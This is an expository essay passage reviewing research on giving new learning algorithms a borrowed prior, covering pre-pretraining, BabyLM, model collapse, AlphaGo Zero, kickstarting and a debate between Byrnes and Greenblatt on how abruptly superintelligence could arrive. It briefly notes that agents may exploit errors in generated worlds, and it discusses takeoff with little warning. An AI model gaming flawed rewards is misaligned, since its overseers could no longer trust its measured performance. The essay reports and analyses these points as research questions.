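Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the version that worked best, every opening bracket is eventually closed, but pairs of different types may cross, as in ([)]. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence. After a short warm-up on these strings, a model with 1 billion weights needed 33% fewer tokens, counting the brackets, to match one trained only on 1.6 billion tokens of English. Warming up on random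 strings made learning worse, which suggests that the benefit came from the structure of the brackets. The model also kept using some of the attention components from the bracket training to process English grammar.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, warmed up language models on sequences of 12 by 12 grids whose cells each take one of ten states. At every step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's new state from its neighbours' states. Each sequence uses a different network, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones, which gives it practice in learning from context. After 164 million tokens of this warm-up, models with up to 3 billion weights reached a given error 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity. This also worked better than warming up on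 ten times as much ordinary text.

A simple program can produce both kinds of exercise. If these exercises worked well enough, a developer could get part of the prior without using a pretrained model, and would have less reason to depend on the companies that own such models.

But in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that much of the gain depended on a weak baseline. They first reproduced a 5.4% improvement from warming up on cellular automata. Making the random starting values of the token representations fifty times smaller alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up's advantage disappeared. With total compute held fixed, neither kind of exercise ever beat training only on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Models also quickly lost their skill at the exercises once training on language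 began. Mixing the exercises in throughout prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' English.

The warm-up still helped a well-initialized model in one case, when it came on top of a fixed budget of 50 or 100 million tokens of English. The benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Abstract exercises may therefore help somewhat when a learner sees as little language as a child, provided that compute is plentiful. The largest run by Lee and colleagues used about seven times as much compute as the largest in the rebuttal, so their result at that scale still needs an independent check.

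### Learning from as many words as a child

The BabyLM challenge tests learning at this scale. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a community effort, begun in 2023, to train good language models on a developmentally realistic number of words. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that models may go through the text ten times, with no limit on compute.

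After the 2023 round, the organisers reported that the best entries did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding, so the results are weak evidence about whether such a model could learn to program or do mathematics. The winners did well mainly because of a better network design. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, but most gained little or nothing. Some teams did well by training a student model with a pretrained teacher. In 2024, the organisers found that scores rose with the amount of compute a team used, which fits the general pattern that compute can replace data.

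Later results have not changed this picture much. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track for language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide was adjusted during training. Research reviewed in *BabyBabelLM* (2025) found that training on speech addressed to children had no consistent benefit for learning grammar in English, French or German. The organisers have added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. The 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese, as announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

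Researchers have closed much of the data gap for basic grammar, mostly through network design, training objectives and repeated passes over the text, with little contribution from curricula. For general text prediction, the teacher in Kim and colleagues' experiment reduced the data needed by less than a factor of two, while the gap is a factor of thousands to a million. But all of these learners use gradient descent. A more efficient algorithm might learn more from the same teaching, or might need it less.

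### Tasks, worlds and rewards

Text is of limited use to a learner that has to act, because the learner also needs tasks and a signal that measures its performance. A useful signal is often hard to write by hand. For example, a robot hand that is rewarded only after it has spun a pen will almost never receive a reward, which was also the problem with Karpathy's early web agent.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, gives this job to GPT-4:

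1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A separate network trains with each of them in simulation.
3. GPT-4 receives statistics from the best run and writes 16 improved versions. The cycle runs five times.

Eureka's rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen with the help of a sequence of easier tasks.

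The networks that learned these skills were small, started from random weights and shared no architecture or vocabulary with GPT-4, so this is one of the clearest examples of transferring a prior to a very different learner. The method can also supply some of the drives that evolution built into the brain. But people still had to define success for every task, and each search took 80 training runs.

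OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2024), has language models choose the tasks as well. One model proposes a new task based on what the agent has learned or failed to learn, and another writes the code for the environment, the reward and the test of success. A further model discards tasks that are too similar to old ones. The agent trains on the rest, and its results guide the next proposal. The models have learned from their training data what people find interesting, and the method uses this to judge which tasks are worth learning next.

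Some newer systems generate the world without writing code. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user or agent can move through. It generates the scene frame by frame and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025, DeepMind described SIMA 2, an agent that learned to play video games from human demonstrations and then improved by practising. A Gemini model set its tasks and scored its attempts, and some of the practice took place in Genie 3's worlds. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, so its improvement doesn't show that a different kind of learner would benefit. Generated worlds can also get the physics wrong, and an agent may learn to exploit the errors.

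Programming avoids that problem because a computer can check the answers exactly. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one pretrained model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. The model earned a reward of 1 − p for inventing a puzzle that it solved in a fraction p of its attempts, or nothing if p was 0 or 1. A puzzle it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75, and one it solved nine times in ten earned 0.1. This rewards puzzles that are hard but possible, so the difficulty rises with the solver's ability, as it does in self-play in Go. The model became better at mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems.

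### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic curricula is that training on model output degrades models, an effect called model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous one, rare cases disappear first and the output eventually becomes repetitive or meaningless.

A simple example shows when this happens. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n measurements, then produces n new ones centred on that estimate for the next generation. The measurements have a fixed variance σ². If every generation discards the old data, each adds an error with variance σ²/n, and the total variance after 100 generations is 100σ²/n. If the data accumulate instead, generation k contributes one kth of the pool, so its error adds σ²/(n k²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the total variance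 stays below 1.65σ²/n however many generations follow. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression in 2024, and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in small language models.

Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is safe partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. Under the first definition, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome over many generations. Both can be right, because a model can lose a little accuracy and still be stable in the long term.

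In practice, the effect of synthetic text depends on its type. Kang and colleagues found that, over one generation, training on rewritten web pages caused no degradation, but training on generated textbooks caused some of the losses that the theory predicts. The generator does not need to have more knowledge than the student. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the generator was trained on the same documents as the student, and a mixture of real and synthetic text still gave the best results. The best synthetic share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion weights to about 25% for one with 6 billion.

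Checking synthetic data can also prevent model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that in linear regression, retraining on synthetic data can improve a model if a checker first discards bad examples, depending on how biased and selective the checker is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked better than training on the full human-written dataset.

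Model collapse is a weak objection to training the first learner of a new kind on material written by existing models, because their prior has to be transferred only once and the original human text would still be available to mix in. The objection would be stronger if each new system then wrote most of the material for the next, without real data or reliable checks.

### What a curriculum cannot carry

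With a reliable checker, a teacher model that rarely succeeds can still produce good training examples. If it solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, which the checker will identify. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, 10,000 attempts yield 100 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the resulting examples are right. Without a checker, 99% are wrong. If the teacher never solves the problem, the checker has no correct solutions to select.

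A synthetic curriculum cannot teach a skill that no existing model has and that nobody can check automatically. One example is choosing a research direction that will prove useful in ten years, since the result comes too late to filter millions of attempts. Another is delicate physical work that simulators reproduce badly. The learner would need human teaching or its own experience in the world to acquire these skills.

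The brain's ability to learn quickly is a more promising case. No existing model learns new skills from as little experience as a person does, so none can demonstrate how. But a computer can easily measure how many examples a learner needs. A developer could have language models write thousands of unfamiliar tasks, then use an outer loop, like the one McCoy and Griffiths ran on artificial languages, to adjust the new algorithm until it learned them from fewer examples. This would still be a search for the prior, so its compute would count towards S, though the search would be better directed than evolution's.

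## Whether human-derived knowledge helps or hinders a stronger learner

Premise 4 is that a borrowed prior does not cap or slow the new learner. It would be false if habits learned from people, or from models trained on their writing, kept a better algorithm near its teachers' level. The best-known evidence for this worry comes from Go, where a program that started with random moves beat programs that had first studied human games.

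### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go has around 10^170 legal positions, far too many for a program to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which narrowed the search with two neural networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo first learned from 30 million positions played by human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

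Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with a single network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each possible move a a probability p_a and estimates the result of the game, v. Training repeats three steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. The moves it tries most often receive the highest search probabilities, π_a. These usually favour much better moves than the network's own first guess.
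2. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves its estimate of the winner, and the second moves its first guess towards the choice made by the search.

A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while its opponent used 48.

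Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network on 29 million games over 40 days. In the ratings below, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

| Program | Start of training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | 5,185 |

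The paper also compares AlphaGo Zero directly with imitation. The team trained a network with the same architecture to predict experts' moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They used nearly the same formula, with π_a set to 1 for the move the person had played. This network started well ahead and stayed better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

Both networks learned by copying, one from a fixed collection of human moves and the other from a search that grew stronger as the network improved. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred previously unknown variations. It learned about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

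### What the Go results leave open

The human-trained network in this comparison never played against itself afterward. The experiment therefore shows that imitation alone reaches a limit, but not that starting with imitation harms later learning.

AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. It used AlphaGo Zero's architecture and self-play algorithm but began training on human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. However, Master relied on hand-chosen board features and on rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to judge a position. AlphaGo Zero used neither, so the human games may have had little to do with the result. Master had also beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human-level play.

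The human games also added little because self-play could replace them within a day, though only by running many games at once. At about 0.4 seconds per move and perhaps 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games that DeepMind ran in three days would take more than twelve years to play one after another. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero was therefore far less sample-efficient than a person, and made up for its lack of a prior with computation.

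The same method worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. The four hours of chess training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. AlphaZero needed a separate network, trained from scratch, for each of the three games.

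More recently, Liu and Wang trained QZero (*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, 2026), which reached about AlphaGo's level without human games and without search during training. It needed only seven GPUs, but it trained for five months.

A Go program can do without human knowledge unusually easily because it has the exact rules, it can play as many games as its computing power allows, and every game ends with a clear winner. Having the exact rules matters less than it once did. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, DeepMind's later program MuZero plans with a model of the game that it learns during play. But MuZero still needs a game to play and a score at the end. A learner that runs a business or a chemistry laboratory can't make five million attempts, and may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Human knowledge is much more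 useful there because the learner can't quickly replace it.

AlphaGo Zero also had more built-in knowledge than the title of its paper suggests. Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointed out that its designers knew Go well and supplied the rules, a suitable representation of the board and the design of the search. Silver and colleagues list some of this knowledge, including that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. So some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary, but nobody removed all of it.

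### Letting go of the teacher

Other experiments gave a reinforcement learner a head start and measured whether the head start later held it back. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as navigating mazes, gathering food and playing laser tag. A score of 100 means human-level performance on every task.

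The teacher was a small network that had scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play. The student was a larger network that learned from its own rewards but also paid a penalty for differing from the teacher:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy between their action probabilities, as in Hinton and colleagues' distillation, and the student chose its own actions, as in on-policy distillation. The number λ sets how strongly the student has to agree. The results depended heavily on what happened to λ during training:

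| Student's training | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| λ stays at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| λ falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| λ falls from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| λ adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

A permanent penalty helped early on but left the student more than ten points below what it would have reached alone. Premise 4 could fail in exactly this way, with a stronger learner stuck near a weaker teacher. Reducing the penalty to zero soon enough removed this limit. To avoid choosing a schedule by hand, the team trained several students in parallel. Weaker students periodically copied the weights and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes, and λ fell almost to zero after 2 billion frames.

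The benefit of having a teacher shrank as the student improved. With the automatic schedule, the student reached a score of 30 about seven times faster than a student without a teacher, but a score of 50 only 1.5 times faster. These figures exclude the teacher's training.

Several teachers worked better than one. With a separate expert for each task, the student reached 73.8, and it reached 50 in less than a ninth of the frames needed by a student without teachers. It also learned a version of laser tag in which rewards were so rare that the expert trained on it had learned nothing. The student applied what it had learned from the expert on an easier version, and λ for the failed expert quickly fell to zero.

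In one maze task, the expert teacher had learned to remember the layout after returning to a random starting point. The student learned this too, but an agent trained on all 30 tasks without teachers never did. Although the teacher supplied only action probabilities, the student couldn't match them without remembering the maze, so copying actions forced it to develop an ability that the actions did not directly display.

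### Passing skills to a different learning algorithm

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied a case closer to the proposal, in which the student may use a different architecture and learning method from the teacher. The teacher supplies a policy (a rule for choosing actions), from which the student learns values (estimates of how much future reward each action will bring).

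In the main test, the teacher had played 400 million frames of each of ten Atari games, which took a week per run on one GPU. The student received the last million steps of the teacher's recorded play and could play only 10 million frames itself, the last 4 million without the teacher's guidance. A student that played the same number of frames without help reached 39% of the teacher's score.

Most existing methods failed. Kickstarting and a method based on demonstrations both lost performance when the teacher's influence ended, and some versions collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that imitation had distorted the student's value estimates. A student can imitate the teacher just by ranking the teacher's action first, but its value estimates have to match the reward that follows. Once the imitation penalty was gone, the student had to relearn them.

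Their own method, QDagger, first trains the student on the teacher's recorded play, combining imitation with ordinary value learning. The student then plays for itself, with an imitation penalty that fades to zero. The student surpassed the teacher in 75% of runs. In another test with a more advanced student, imitation alone roughly matched the teacher, a constant penalty beat the teacher but soon levelled off, and only the version with a fading penalty kept improving.

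This advanced student had a much deeper network and a newer version of value learning. It passed its teacher within 5 million frames and stayed ahead of an identical student without a teacher for all 50 million frames of training. The student without a teacher needed another 50 million frames to catch up. On a harder task, making a simulated human body run, the teacher sped up learning for only the first 10 million steps, after which students with and without a teacher performed about equally.

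Continuing to train the old network gave mixed results. In the running task, its performance eventually got worse, perhaps because networks lose plasticity after long training. But in a task that involved steering a simulated balloon through the stratosphere, continued training beat every transfer to a new architecture. The old agent had trained for 40 days, on a wider region than the new agents, and its weights apparently held knowledge that the transfer did not capture.

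DrQ, a method designed to learn from little data, beat another method, Rainbow, when both started from scratch with a small amount of play, but Rainbow did better when both had a teacher. Agarwal and colleagues speculate that a method's performance after long training is a better guide than its performance with little data to how well it will use a teacher. If so, an algorithm could learn very efficiently by itself and still make poor use of a teacher's knowledge.

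These are useful precedents for changing the learning method, but all the students still used gradient descent, and each practised the task its teacher already knew. They are therefore much stronger evidence about transferring skill at a game than about transferring a general ability to learn.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

Language models now go through a similar sequence on a far larger scale, first imitating human text and then learning from rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Despite its name, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because it was pretrained on human text.

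Such gains could mean that the model learned new methods, or that it became more reliable at methods it already had. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt than the pretrained models they came from, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while narrowing the range of what it tries. Distillation from a stronger teacher extended that range.

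Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion later that year with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt, and the largest gains came where the original had been weakest. As is common in such training, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. The team periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version, so the student did not stay tied to its starting point, as with the falling λ in kickstarting.

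The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among existing habits and longer training can build new ones. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, and neither compared a pretrained model with one that had learned to reason without human text. A model without pretraining would rarely earn a reward, as Karpathy found with his early web agent.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes roughly estimated how much pretraining and later training each contribute to a model's ability. He imagined a difficult proof that a network with random weights would produce with probability 10^-50, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a fully trained one with probability 30%. In bits, the measure used earlier for priors, pretraining contributes about 156 and later training about 8. Pretraining's share under these invented numbers is 95%, a little less than the 99% he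 mentions. He noted that the balance could change as developers scale up reinforcement learning. The last 8 bits also matter more than their small share suggests, because they raise the chance of producing the proof from 0.1% to 30%.

### The dispute over imitation

Byrnes sharply distinguishes LLMs from the brain-like AGI he expects. During pretraining, he argues, an LLM turns observations directly into behaviour, becoming more likely to write the continuations it sees in its training text. In a person, seeing and hearing others trains predictions about sights and sounds, but acting requires commands to the muscles, and nothing automatically converts those predictions into commands. People copy each other because they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, or be put off it after seeing an enemy do so.

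*Foom & Doom 1* argues that imitation quickly gives LLMs impressive abilities but tends to limit them to roughly what humans already know. It compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which had to learn from nothing but could then surpass the human level. It also cites children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, and argues that an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never do this.

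Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments. He mainly disputed how suddenly the new kind of AI would arrive, partly on the grounds that almost any approach lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. The brain does not imitate on the scale of an LLM, but he thought a modified version of the brain's algorithm would probably perform better if it also did 10^26 FLOP of imitation on the best available data. He pointed out that Go programs using human games and rules of thumb had come fairly close to the best players.

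Byrnes answered with the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he is talking about when he says something she doesn't understand. Byrnes expected that it would hinder her understanding if someone installed a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. He agreed that being able to predict what Bob would say, by contrast, would be useful to her. From this he concluded that a new system that included imitation would be no better than an LLM, and probably worse.

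Greenblatt replied that he did not mean a reflex of this kind. LLMs trained on miscellaneous code become better at many other things, and he thinks people absorb skills from one another in a similar, largely unconscious way. His argument did not depend on whether this is called imitation or prediction. He was asking whether developers could find some use for human data, not whether the brain's algorithm would use it without modification.

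The experiments count against Byrnes's broadest claim, that including imitation in training limits the result. Students trained with kickstarting and with QDagger surpassed the teachers they had imitated, and AlphaGo Master became far stronger than the human players whose games it had studied. Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. But the original AlphaGo also started by imitating human games, so his comparison includes a system that imitated people and still surpassed earlier programs.

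His worry about a permanent reflex has better support. The module in Alice's brain resembles the constant λ, which did hold students back. Several methods also collapsed on Atari, which shows that imitation can interfere with another kind of learning even after the imitation stops. The maze result is evidence against the worry, because pressure to copy actions produced a working memory. None of these students had to understand language or ideas, so the results can't settle what would happen to Alice.

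The Nicaraguan case shows that children can create a language without one to copy, but it does not show that copying one is harmful. Children who hear or see a full language from birth learn it within a few years, whereas the new sign language took successive groups of children to develop. Linguists who believe in an inborn capacity for grammar cite the case as evidence for it. If they are right, the case supports premise 1, because the children would have been relying on a prior that evolution supplied.

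Byrnes's distinction between imitation and prediction allows more uses for a pretrained model as a prior than his conclusion suggests. A pretrained network outputs probabilities for what a person would write next. A chatbot imitates people by sampling from these probabilities and using the result as its own reply. Another system could use the same probabilities only to predict what people will say, and choose its actions separately according to its own goals. A brain-like learner could also read what an LLM had written, as a person might read a book. Byrnes's objection applies mainly to a learner that copies the LLM's behaviour and keeps it.

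A learner that stops imitating its teacher needs another source of guidance. In Go and Atari, the score provided this and also showed when the learner had surpassed its teacher. Without a reliable score, removing the teacher too early leaves the learner with little to learn from, while keeping it too long risks the performance cap that Schmitt and colleagues measured.

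## Whether borrowing a prior makes the breakthrough more abrupt

According to conclusion A, once developers can borrow a prior, the effort of searching for one no longer delays or smooths a breakthrough. Delaying and smoothing are different effects. A search could go on for decades in obscure laboratories and then suddenly succeed, or it could produce a better system every year until one became superhuman. Borrowing would bring the breakthrough forward in both cases but would make it more abrupt only in the second.

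Abruptness has three parts, which can also change separately:

- speed, meaning the time from when the new kind of AI is still unimpressive to when it is superhuman
- size, meaning how far the new system exceeds the best earlier AI of any kind
- warning, meaning how much outsiders can learn beforehand about what is coming

A new algorithm could take ten years to become superhuman, and outsiders could still have no warning if one secretive company did all the work. Another could go from toy problems to its best performance in a week, yet be only slightly better than the LLMs already in use.

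### How borrowing could speed things up

Suppose engineers have found the brain's learning rule but not the settings and drives that make it work well. Without a borrowed prior, they would have to find these by trial and error, and outsiders might see each version do a little better than the last. If a pretrained model supplied the missing parts, the engineers could skip most of those versions.

Borrowing could also shorten training, as it did for the converted transformers, which needed at most 2% of the original compute. The time saved depends on how long training would otherwise take. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would train in a couple of weeks, assuming that faster hardware, parallel copies and less wasted time would let it learn over a hundred times faster than a child. Borrowing could then save two weeks at most. If a less efficient algorithm needed a year on a large cluster,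 borrowing could save most of that year.

Finally, the new system could combine an LLM's broad knowledge with a better way of learning. It would then learn better than LLMs without knowing less, which would make the jump larger. But the faster an algorithm learns, the less time borrowed knowledge saves. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines asking a newly built superintelligence about cryptocurrency, which its training didn't cover. He expects that after a day of reading and trying out code, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

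### Greenblatt's case for a smoother arrival

Greenblatt expects weaker versions of a new algorithm to come before the complete one, and he thinks developers might combine them with LLMs. Progress would then continue existing trends, perhaps faster, instead of starting a separate trend from scratch.

As an invented example, suppose LLMs score 60 on a broad test of ability, and successive versions of the new algorithm score 20, 40, 55 and 100 by themselves. Few people would notice the first three, and the fourth would beat the best earlier system by 40 points. Combined with an LLM, the same four versions might score 62, 70, 82 and 100. The largest jump would then be 18 points, and the first of the four versions would already show an improvement over the LLM alone. Companies would also have a reason to sell the early hybrids, so customers and outside testers would see them.

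Another commenter under the essay gave a reason to expect useful partial versions. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to help or at least do no harm, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were useful individually. If there are 20, developers who found only some of them might have a very expensive AGI, or one as capable as an unskilled person. A third commenter replied that engineers may not find the parts in the order in which they evolved. Inventors developed the modern steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

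Combining partial versions with an LLM could make them more useful, because the LLM could do the work of parts that engineers have not yet found. This requires the two to fit together, and Byrnes doubts that they will. He thinks that, apart from the cortex's algorithm, LLM developers already know about the brain's useful techniques, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

### What counts as a warning

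Byrnes estimates that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get a new kind of AI from first doing something impressive to superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his reading, the equivalent figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid LLM development, is millions of person-years. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week.

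His standard for "impressive" includes helping with AI research, opening large commercial opportunities or just being visibly intelligent. LLMs already meet it, so a new kind of AI will attract little attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. Before then, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has a few successes and some enthusiasts but is ignored by most people.

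This is also his answer to Greenblatt's hybrids. His claim covers only the research from the first impressive results that LLMs can't match to superintelligence. A hybrid no better than an LLM comes before that interval, so it doesn't count as part of the takeoff, however long it has been in use.

The reply keeps Byrnes's estimate consistent but makes the interval depend on how good LLMs are. As LLMs improve, the new algorithm has to do more before it counts as impressive, so less of its development falls inside the interval. Its lead over the best earlier system also shrinks. Two years measured this way could therefore follow a much longer period in which specialists had good reason to be concerned. For example, a small system that learned unfamiliar tasks from a thousandth of the usual data would be a clear warning to anyone who tested it, even if no company could sell it.

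Byrnes gives other reasons to expect little warning. Training needs so little compute that developers are under no pressure to earn revenue quickly. Their engineers would also gain more by improving the system than by preparing the current version for customers. If a system keeps learning, a test may miss what the system will be able to do later. A developer with a large lead and good secrecy could choose to proceed slowly, but he thinks this would add months at most.

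Borrowing weakens some of these reasons. A company that builds on its own LLM already has customers, standard tests and a product to improve, so it would probably release a useful hybrid. A small group working privately with a downloaded model would not have these incentives to release one.

### Moving through the human range

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. He expects early versions to need about a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, and he thinks closing that gap will take a while. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, as estimated earlier, training such a system would take 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times as much as GPT-4.

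He also tried to estimate how much more compute a system needs to go from skilled human ability to strongly superhuman ability. He measured ability in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's abilities vary. In Go, he put a skilled player about 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 SD above it, a gap of 5.5 SD. AlphaGo Zero improved by perhaps 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

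For LLMs in 2025, he put the gain at only about 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. He expected about 1.2 SD when AI matched the best humans, but could easily imagine a rise to between 4 and 6. He also equated two years of AI progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, or 20-fold per year. At that pace, the 5.5 SD would take:

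| Gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 5.5 SD | Time at 20-fold per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 300,000-fold | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 SD | 40,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| 4 SD | 24-fold | 13 months |
| 6 SD | 8-fold | 8 months |

These times assume that the first success already uses most of the compute available. If it used only a thousandth, the developer could scale up a thousandfold almost at once. At 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute, that would add 12 SD, enough to cover the whole distance in a single training run. At 1 SD per tenfold increase, it would add 3 SD, a little over half the distance.

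The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on the hardware used for the first success. Greenblatt expects it to happen on a large cluster, because more compute can make up for a crude algorithm's inefficiency. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

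Borrowing a prior could make the breakthrough either less or more abrupt. It might let a crude algorithm do something useful on a large cluster years before it could succeed without the prior. But if borrowing also greatly reduces the compute needed for the first successful run, it leaves more unused compute for the next one.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less compute than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The estimate applies only if no better-resourced group has built powerful AI first and other groups aren't deliberately holding back. He put the chance of a sudden algorithmic advance worth at least two years of progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. He expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with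 some chance of a decade. He also regarded the huge investment in AI as evidence for his view, because he would expect it with a gradual takeoff but not a sudden one, though he thought this evidence was only strong enough to double the odds.

### The record of language models

Byrnes returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The development of a new approach should be sudden if researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding it, and gradual if they need thousands of person-years to find many small improvements that together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes favours the first view and asked which one the history of LLMs supports.

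Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with ablations, which remove one component of a model at a time and measure how much worse it gets. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Using other research, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Together these account for at most a hundredfold gain, which leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain.

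MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, explains that most of the rest came from innovations that save more compute at larger scales. The main ones were the switch from recurrent networks to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as a recurrent network in small models and 10N times in large ones. A developer who moves from small transformers to large ones appears to gain another factor of ten from better algorithms, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

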